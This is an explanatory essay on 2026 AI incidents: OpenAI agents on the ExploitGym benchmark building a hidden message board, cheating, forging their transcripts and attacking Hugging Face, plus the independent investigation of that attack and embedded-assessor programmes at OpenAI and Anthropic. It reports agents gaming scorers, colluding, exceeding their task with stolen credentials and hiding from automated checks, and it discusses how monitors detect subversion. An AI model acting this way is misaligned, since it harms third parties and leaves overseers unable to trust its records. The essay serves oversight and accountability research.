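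Of these changes, the network controls and live monitoring probably matter most, because they don't rely on the agent's cooperation. Clearer instructions would help, but in AISI's replays Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even when told not to. However, the controls may make the tests less realistic. If a range blocks most of the internet, a capable model may more easily recognise it as an exercise. AISI says it wants to keep the realism these tests need, which will be difficult if the model can see what the network blocks.

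## The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, the same month as AISI's incident, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must exploit a particular software vulnerability and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but a few found they could leave notes for one another in a store of software packages inside OpenAI. About 1,200 agents eventually used this unsanctioned message board, mostly to work on ways of cheating. About 700 of them joined the attack, which compromised part of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

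When AISI investigated Mythos 5, it could study one main transcript closely and replay it with altered information. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had over a thousand transcripts, most of them far too long for a person to read, and could not run the model that had produced most of them. The agents had also spent days looking for ways to falsify their own transcripts. Investigators had to find out how complete and genuine the records were before they could explain the agents' behaviour.

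### Three inquiries into one attack

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it with its own agents. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) traces how the intruder got in and moved from system to system. The company used GLM 5.2, an open-source model, for the analysis. The accompanying replay, which has the same title, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The company recovered them from logs on a code sandbox, according to a passage skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

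The same passage describes the intruder as "an autonomous AI agent". A victim can learn from its logs what happened to its systems, but not reliably how many agents were involved or what they were trying to do. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the later count of about 700 replaced a belief that there had been only one or two.

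OpenAI's own inquiry began with a security alert on 19 July. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and learned that it had already replaced two of these credentials in response to the intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. The two companies had collected their evidence separately, so the match left little doubt about where the attack came from.

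OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its key findings and suggest improvements. OpenAI's inquiry covered the intrusion, the state of its defences, the causes in training, the repairs and earlier warnings. On 26 May, an internal team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, staff responding to an alert linked it to ExploitGym agents using a message board, but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the package store. OpenAI replaced the store and resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later.

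OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the board or its significance. It concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. People had seen the decisive evidence weeks before the attack, but it did not reach those who could have acted on it.

The third inquiry examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, carried it out at OpenAI's offices. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. The two documents run to 91 and 37 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They are not fully independent evidence, because OpenAI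 drew on the outside investigation for its own report. The outside investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or try to confirm it.

### Seven questions and three visits

On 29 July, the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they tried to conceal their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark contributed to their behaviour. The first six closely followed questions that METR had proposed for inquiries of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh.

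The original plan was to spend two days at OpenAI, but the investigation took six days over three visits because each visit exposed gaps in the data that the next was meant to fill.

| Visit | Transcripts | Message-board records | State of the findings afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | 150,000 entries, then all 1.2 million late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
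| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | All 1.2 million entries | Types of message mapped; unclear how sophisticated the cooperation was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 in all | The same | Collective projects traced from start to finish; falsified records found |

The 1.2 million entries contained just over 70,000 messages and files, because agents had split each file into hundreds or thousands of entries. The transcripts included the agents' raw written reasoning. Wijk and colleagues also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for any further data.

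### How the first set of transcripts fell short

OpenAI had assembled the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domains or of the vulnerabilities the agents used. A security team can reasonably start reconstructing a break-in this way, but the resulting sample is a poor basis for estimating how many agents took part or what they typically did, because nobody knows which agents the search missed.

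During the second visit, the investigators checked their set of transcripts against the message board. They drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could identify which agent wrote the message for only three of these. OpenAI later did so for six of the fifteen with a more detailed search. It then searched for the agents behind about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of the messages. Allowing for some it had missed, OpenAI estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the activity.

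The investigators had asked for broader data before the second visit, but OpenAI had preferred to go ahead with what it had already shared because collecting the rest would take substantial time. Once the sampling showed how much was missing, OpenAI used a much simpler selection rule and supplied all 1,196 ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the location of the main message board. Some of these were already in the first set. Of the total, 1,074 came from an unreleased research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol.

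The wider set included nearly every author, so the investigators could also follow a message from the agent that wrote it to the agents that read it and acted on it. Before this, they had not been sure that a name on the board always referred to the same agent. They had also misread "PHASEONE", which appeared all over the board, as a stage in one of the collective projects. It was actually part of the names of two agents with the same task. The first had started the board. The second took over its notes and was one of the main organisers. While active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments that agents gave one another.

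### Coverage and timing

The investigators repeated the tracing test on the full set, with 100 new messages from 7 to 13 July. For 93 of them, an AI analyst found the exact action that wrote the message. For another six, it identified an agent in the set but not the action, mostly because the transcript ended too early or because a restart of the agent's working environment had erased part of it. It could not trace the remaining message.

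Wijk and colleagues conclude from this that the agents in their set wrote well over 95% of the messages, and that the transcripts capture a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. The 95% Wilson intervals are 95% to 99.8% for 99 of 100 and 86% to 97% for 93 of 100, so the sample alone would allow somewhat lower figures. A separate estimate, based on how long the restarts lasted, put the loss from restarts at 3% to 4%, which is consistent with these figures.

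The test covers only what agents wrote on the main board, but they also communicated in other parts of the package store and through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that passed through the store, a figure the investigators find plausible but did not check carefully. By the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, agents had again gained administrator rights and could probably have deleted or changed messages. The investigators saw failed attempts to do this from before 14 July, but they had no transcripts from the following week.

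The transcripts gave only rough start and end times, with no times for individual actions. To put events in order, the investigators used moments when an agent happened to learn the time, for instance by asking its computer for the date. They then spread the entries between two such moments evenly. If entries $a$ and $b$ have known times $t_a$ and $t_b$, the estimated time of an entry $k$ between them is

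$$\hat{t}_k = t_a + \frac{k-a}{b-a}\,(t_b - t_a)$$

Estimating missing times from their neighbours assumes that every step takes equally long, which is wrong whenever one command takes an hour. To measure the error, the investigators hid known times one at a time and estimated them the same way. Over about 139,000 cases, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. Nearly 300 were off by more than that, the worst by about nine hours. The test also makes the method look more accurate than it is, because known times tend to come in clusters, where the gaps to fill are short.

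OpenAI then looked up the exact times of 20 actions. The investigators thought they knew ten of these times, and they were right to within seconds. Their estimates of the other ten were right to within a few minutes. None of these estimates was bad, but because there were only ten, the Wilson interval still allows for up to 28% of such estimates being bad.

The estimated times are accurate enough to show that the board came before the attack and that hundreds of agents joined within hours of a breakthrough. They are less reliable for determining which agent first had an idea. Three agents appear to have falsified records somewhat before the one whose method spread across the board. Wijk and colleagues offer several explanations, including that the estimated times are wrong.

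### The search for forged records

The agents had a reason to falsify their transcripts. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them if they hadn't used the intended vulnerability. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the flag. Instead, they spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate.

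At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, contain forged entries, in which the recorded command or its output differs from what happened. The true number is probably higher, because the AI model that searched for forgeries missed several known cases, including one by the agent that had started the board. All the forgeries the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and some were labelled as fakes. An earlier search for deception, run on the smaller set, had missed this kind of forgery. The investigators discovered it only when they followed up that search and then ran a new one aimed at tampering.

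A successful forgery might leave no evidence. Wijk and colleagues answer that they saw only crude tests, and would expect to have seen more sophisticated attempts as well if any agent had managed a forgery that removed all evidence of itself. This argument is reasonable, and the messages on the board support it, since agents that were so open about their methods would probably have announced a better one. But the investigators did not search the board thoroughly for such announcements. They also found many attempts to edit transcripts after the fact, but none that had worked by 13 July.

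OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of the agents' actions affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. However, the outside investigators found altered outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI had given them. Both statements could be true if OpenAI means only attempts to change a log afterwards, or if its monitors use a different record. Otherwise they conflict, and neither report settles which is the case. This may be the most important open question about the incident for anyone who relies on transcripts as evidence.

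### AI agents as analysts

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was three million, reading 1,300 of them would take one person about a century of full-time work. At the highest rate OpenAI allowed the investigators, 400 million tokens a minute, AI models could read them in about ten minutes. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed further agents. The investigators used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript.

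They organised much of this work as twelve sweeps of the whole set, each for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving people or helping other agents. In each sweep, the model read every transcript in sections, listed the relevant entries and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, went back to some of the transcripts and wrote a report. The investigators then checked selected passages themselves. Anthropic's audits also moved from broad search to close reading, but here AI models did more of the close reading. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators did not have time to read the results of every sweep.

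Some of the analysts' mistakes were ordinary. One overlooked a large part of the data when making a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. More worryingly, GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-looking description. The analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second analyst review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

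GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught no analyst lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed, and they point out that reading about colluding agents might encourage an analyst to collude. Using a model from another company would have reduced this worry. Hugging Face had done so for its own analysis, but it was working with its own data, while the investigators were handling confidential transcripts at OpenAI's offices.

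The risk of error varies by finding. If an analyst traces a message to its author, a person can check by opening the transcript, but it is much harder to check a conclusion that something hardly ever happened. Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, and they are less confident in their account than they would be for a simpler incident. They also say the work would have been completely infeasible without AI in the time they had.

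### The seven answers

The investigators call their answers preliminary. The evidence behind some of them is much better than behind others.

| Question | Answer | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | The research model, about 95%; GPT-5.6 Sol, about 5% | Strong, though other models may have played a small part; the research model's purpose rests on OpenAI's word |
| What instructions? | ExploitGym tasks that allowed only one stated vulnerability | Strong |
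| What sequence of events? | Message board on 8 July, credentials found on 10 July, attack from 11 July | Strong for the main events; technical details of the break-in come from the two companies |
| What reasoning? | Mostly a wish to learn how the scorer worked, and to help other agents | Moderate: an AI analyst sorted the motives, with little checking |
| Any concealment? | Often from automated checks, rarely from people | Strong for the first part, weak for the second |
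| Any collaboration? | Yes, among hundreds of agents | Strong: messages and transcripts agree |
| Did the benchmark contribute? | Yes, through impossible tasks | Moderate: no experiment tested it |

An AI analyst sorted the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 cited getting access to the scorer or information about it, 89 cited getting solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 cited helping the other agents. The analyst judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The outside investigators' account fits the order of events better, because the agents already knew how to produce the correct flags when they turned to Hugging Face. But the two motives overlap, since an agent could use old records to study either the solutions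 or the scoring.

The agents generally knew that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to take part, and another blocked a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering. None of them warned a human, and a sweep of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so.

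The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is the most vulnerable to the analysts' weaknesses. It depends on a search that found almost nothing, and the model that did the searching tended to excuse deception when it found it. OpenAI also found little evidence that agents tried to thwart human reviewers, but both searches were for something that a careful agent would leave out of its reasoning.

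OpenAI's figures help with the last question. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never produced a correct answer from any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Relative to their numbers, unsolved tasks were therefore far more likely to come up than solved ones:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

This is strong evidence that impossible tasks drove agents to the board, although very hard tasks might have had the same effect. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be exploited in the intended way, which would be at least 269 tasks. If so, models must have given correct answers to at least about 70 impossible tasks. The estimate may be too high, or some of the correct answers may have come from cheating, which OpenAI's scoring would not have caught because it didn't check how an agent got the flag.

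### Who set the terms

The investigators could not run the research model that did most of the damage. OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident and told them that its own researchers could not use it either. One reader commented under the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that there seemed to be no good reason to bar the company's researchers from it permanently. Without the model, nobody could replay the incident as AISI had done with Mythos 5. One agent had written "task impossible, peers doing it", and a replay could have removed each of these two conditions in turn to test whether it affected the agent's behaviour. The answers about motive therefore rest on what the agents wrote.

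OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, explaining that agents first gained administrator rights over the package store on the first date and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on the second. But nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later, and the investigators saw only one from before OpenAI wiped the store on 6 July. The dates exclude the first message boards, which appeared during training in May, and the agents' further intrusion into OpenAI's own systems up to 19 July. The agreement also ruled out any judgement on OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation and its planned repairs.

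OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations of the agents' raw reasoning to thirty (the private version had over a hundred), so the investigators paraphrased others. It also cut details such as the number of restarts and the size of agents' budgets to protect intellectual property. In return, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions without letting them say so, and they state that it had not.

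Another commenter on LessWrong objected that this "cannot be called an independent report in any sense". The commenter argued that OpenAI had broad editorial control through its right to redact, and that a company unhappy with the findings could end the arrangement, refuse future access or withhold free credits. In the report, the investigators had already said that they took no payment apart from the credits and that they stand by their claims and conclusions. They also acknowledged that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that these concerns affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction.

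The comment goes too far, because the investigators read unredacted transcripts, tested OpenAI's first selection and found it inadequate, and published findings that embarrassed the company. But its point about pressure is sound, and the investigators largely concede it. Their statement about redactions protects readers against hidden cuts, but not against softer wording or limits the agreement placed on what could be asked. An embedded assessor with standing access would have less need to request each dataset, but could be under the same pressure.

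Evidence that OpenAI does not control is a better safeguard. The agents left public traces across the internet, and researchers from several organisations used only these for Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September. It reports many behaviours that nobody had described before, such as agents ignoring a warning from Hugging Face and trying to remove traces of their work. Trying to remove traces seems to conflict with the finding that agents rarely hid from people, although an agent might delete files for other reasons. Public traces contain far less of the agents' reasoning than the transcripts do, so they are much better for testing claims about what the agents did than claims about why.

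### What a fuller investigation would ask

METR had set out its own idea of such an inquiry in late July. It wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports. The central questions would be what motives drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment gave rise to them. Ideally, independent researchers would do the work or at least review it. Three of METR's questions were missing from the agreement with OpenAI:

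- whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern of similar incidents
- whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances
- how the behaviour arose in training, and how developers could correct it

OpenAI's report partly answers the last question. On 8 May, during training, an agent received a task that depended on files it could not reach. It tried and failed to get them through the package store, but happened to leave a file there. Within days, other agents were using such files to ask one another for help. According to the timeline in Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI began training the highly persistent research model on 11 June. This model could benefit from messages that earlier models had left. The agents that attacked Hugging Face may therefore have learned to use a secret message board before the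 test began.

OpenAI searched the written reasoning from past training runs for signs of this behaviour. In runs that contributed to the research model, cheating and probing of systems outside the task became more common as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Training sometimes rewarded such conduct directly. One agent, which had to recreate a software library without seeing it, broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI believes the habit of messaging grew out of legitimate training in which agents cooperate through an official tool.

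This explanation is plausible, but the suspected rewards may not have caused the behaviour to increase during training. The model was also becoming more capable, which would have made it better at breaking into systems. A stronger test would be to retrain the model without the suspect episodes and compare the results, as Goodfire did on a small scale with the OLMo 2 models. That would be expensive for a large model, and OpenAI has stopped all training of this one. Nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of its training evidence.

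The question about worse harm is probably the hardest to answer from records alone. One agent decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines for ethical reasons, even though it kept using stolen credentials. This shows that some agents had limits, but finding those limits would require running the model in new situations. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI ran the model with the instructions and software of its public coding agent, and the tendency to break into outside systems during ExploitGym fell to less than 1% of its former level. If that result holds up, the behaviour depends heavily on deployment conditions, and an investigator who looked only at training would miss much of the explanation.

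More evidence of the broader pattern emerged in early September, when researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. The researchers had rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

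On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose misaligned behaviour, and which kinds of example it will report. It also published six reports on unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. The company is also introducing a process for staff to report safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Such a process might have helped in May and June, when staff saw the message board but the people in charge of incident response did not hear of it. However, the framework is voluntary, and outsiders revealed the wiki episode.

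## Outside assessors and the division of work

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI and had to ask the company for every dataset. An embedded assessor works inside a company for weeks or months, ideally with the same access as an employee. On 12 September 2026, just over two weeks after the investigators published their findings, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company host such assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise the same day. OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

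OpenAI has supported outside testing since the launch of GPT-4, mostly on model versions close to release. Apollo Research argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on facts about a company's procedures that nobody can learn by prompting the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model is running.

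### What the four organisations examine

OpenAI chose Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's description of the work assigned to the first three, and Transluce has published its own terms.

| Assessor | Subject | Main material |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring records |
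| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models, selected internal tests, many transcripts, safety documents |

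A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. With a series of them, an assessor can see when a behaviour appeared.

Apollo has the broadest assignment. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months. They are looking for subversion, which means attempts by a model to undermine the methods that align or control it or its successors. In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo sets out four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence:

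1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming find no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors or people would detect subversive reasoning.

The claims need different evidence, and the third depends heavily on the fourth. Suppose that a model attempts subversion in a share $r$ of its $N$ internal sessions, and that the monitors detect a share $d$ of the attempts. If they detect none at all, the 95% upper limit on $r$ is about

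$$r < \frac{3}{N d}$$

With a million sessions and monitors that catch half of all attempts, a clean record means at most about 6 attempts per million sessions. If the monitors catch only 1%, the same record allows for up to about 300 per million. Apollo therefore has to estimate the detection rate $d$ before it can interpret the absence of incidents, and $d$ is probably lowest for models that are good at concealment.

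All the doubts about evaluation awareness apply to the second claim, so the first matters more. In earlier work, Apollo and OpenAI found that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can come to favour the grader's preferences over users' instructions. Such a model might pass a test by working out what the grader favours. Assessors could find the cause in the training records even if the test did not reveal it.

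METR's assignment is narrower than that of the Hugging Face investigators, but METR can run checkpoints from the chosen training run and design its own experiments on them. The Hugging Face investigators could not run the model that did most of the damage. METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run and is to look for failures that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors missed. It cannot establish whether the run is typical of the others. OpenAI and METR have also tentatively agreed on another test of the company's monitors.

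Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve their models, so it is hardly an audit. Goodfire will still publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the work looks a lot like contract work, but he welcomes it because it gives OpenAI more help with interpretability.

Transluce is assessing the tests rather than the models, and OpenAI's claims of progress in alignment depend partly on those tests. If a test for deception misses most deception, a better score on it is little evidence that a model deceives less. Transluce can also run some of its own tests on the same models and compare the results with OpenAI's.

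### The rules inside OpenAI

OpenAI's protocols cover scope, a secure environment, disputes, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors' announcements show how some of these provisions work in practice.

OpenAI decides what each assessor sees. Transluce can ask for more during its six-week assessment, which begins in early December, and will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. The public reporting puts some pressure on OpenAI to agree, but Transluce can't ask for material it has no reason to know exists.

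**Secure on-site work.** OpenAI supplies the devices, computing power and workspace, and must approve each member of Transluce's team. Working on the company's machines lets assessors handle material that the company would never send off-site. It also means that the company runs the system they use for analysis.

Disagreements go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. The committee doesn't report to the people who run the training, but it is still part of OpenAI's governance.

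**Staff interviews.** OpenAI has a list of employees Apollo may interview. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo would have to find this in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it before publishing it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but could not repeat what the engineer said.

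This rule has a fair basis, because a remark over lunch may be wrong. But a process that begins by informing the employer gives little protection to an employee who wants to raise a concern in confidence.

**Conflicts of interest.** Transluce takes no payment for the pilot beyond computing costs. OpenAI can screen its staff for conflicts, and the protocols provide for disclosures and cool-off periods. In other kinds of auditing, a cool-off period is usually a wait before someone moves between the auditor and the company. Goodfire is an example of why these safeguards matter. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

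Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on tests, internal use and detectability. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce has editorial control with similar limits, and the committee will get Transluce's unredacted report. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about such models. This is a serious restriction if some of the worst risks arise during internal use. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, which attackers could exploit before they are fixed, but less obviously justified for a finding about a model's character.

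Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says its pilot isn't comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Mowshowitz's view seems about right. He is glad that OpenAI is doing this voluntarily and with credible partners, but thinks it falls well short of Altman's pledge.

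### Anthropic's programme

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, made embedded evaluators the first of three steps towards slowing the growth of AI capabilities. The other two are coordination among companies in democratic countries and then among governments worldwide. Companies that promise to slow down need a way to show that they have. The evaluators would verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for its competitors.

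Anthropic has made several agreements with outside assessors. On 18 September, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, will lead embedded evaluation work that includes red-teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. On 15 October, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

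The first result came three weeks later, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, a question central to any promise to slow down, but it isn't an alignment audit. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them, to avoid helping other developers. METR lists the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

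Anthropic's programme appears to offer better access than OpenAI's, but its first report still left the public largely dependent on METR's judgement. By November, Amodei wanted legislation to include embedded evaluators, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, and limits on the pace of development (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

### Three schemes for comparison

*Auditing large language models*, by Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), presents the oldest of three published schemes for organising this work. The scheme divides audits into three layers. Governance audits examine the company that develops a model. Model audits examine the model after its initial training but before release. Application audits examine the products people build with it. Each layer is meant to inform the others.

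Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise patients' records. The governance auditors find that the developer expects medical customers but has assigned nobody to handle reports of medical errors. They pass the list of expected uses to the model auditors, who test the model on medical texts and discover that it sometimes mixes up two drugs in a long record. The auditors of the hospital's product, who might otherwise have tested only short records, then test long ones and find that busy doctors overlook the mistake. They report their findings to the developer, and the governance auditors check at their next audit whether anybody acted on them.

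OpenAI's programme mostly covers the model layer, with some governance work on monitoring, and doesn't cover the products of OpenAI's customers. The 2023 scheme also has a gap, because it puts the model audit between initial training and release, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing. Apollo and METR can examine training itself.

A second scheme grades how much confidence an audit can support. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026), published by AVERI, a non-profit institute that works on AI auditing, with co-authors, defines four AI Assurance Levels. AAL-1 consists of time-limited audits of particular systems, much like the outside testing that companies already commission. At AAL-2 and AAL-3, auditors get progressively deeper access and rely less on the company's word. AAL-4 is continuous verification that would hold up even if the company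 tried to deceive the auditor.

OpenAI's pilots are probably close to the bottom of this scale. OpenAI controls what the assessors can see, and the pilots whose length assessors have reported last from six weeks to four months. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is ongoing, as AAL-4 requires, but that isn't enough, because to resist deception METR would also need ways to check that the records on Anthropic's computers are complete. The sampling test in the Hugging Face investigation did this on a small scale, by taking messages from a separate record and looking for their authors.

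The third scheme concerns access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, define three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive |

Grey-box access gives evaluators more than inputs and outputs but less than full white-box access. Charnock and colleagues believe the levels correspond to different standards of "appropriate access" in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They treat the time an evaluator gets separately. An evaluator with AL3 access for two days might well learn less than one with AL2 access for three months.

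Transluce's terms look most like AL2, since it gets raw written reasoning, transcripts and safety documents, but only a selection of OpenAI's tests. Goodfire is harder to place because it works on model internals, which is white-box access, but its assignment concerns training runs and doesn't obviously require comprehensive information about anything else. A company that advertises "deep access" should therefore state the level of access to the model separately from the level of access to information.

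Charnock also co-wrote *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. The paper recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear ways to escalate concerns. It also recommends that assessments cover three areas from the start: monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions that limit those agents, and model alignment. OpenAI's four assignments cover alignment well and monitoring in part. None focuses mainly on security controls and permissions, though weaknesses there let agents take over OpenAI's store of software packages before the attack.

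### Capture by the host

Auditors who work beside a company's staff every day may become reluctant to criticise them. For *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks and end up with friends on the staff. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture."

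Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR had a conflict of interest long before anyone received a company badge. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

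Anthropic responds that evaluators should have expertise in testing advanced models, hold no equity in the company, and not depend on it financially or operationally. These criteria deal with money and don't address the main objection, which is about friendship. Accenture may not fit them easily, because it earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI and so has a commercial interest in customers trusting the technology. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and Anthropic acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation.

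METR's record answers doubts about its independence better than any rule could. It took part in an investigation that embarrassed OpenAI, and it told readers how much Anthropic had removed from its November report. This doesn't prove that METR would publish something that might end its access. Rotating the assessors would help, as would having their main judgements reviewed by a second organisation with different funders and no staff in the developer's offices.

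### What redaction can hide

Amodei's proposal lets Anthropic remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company that reserves this right from the start has "already lost the game in terms of safety." Edwards expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial rather than technical.

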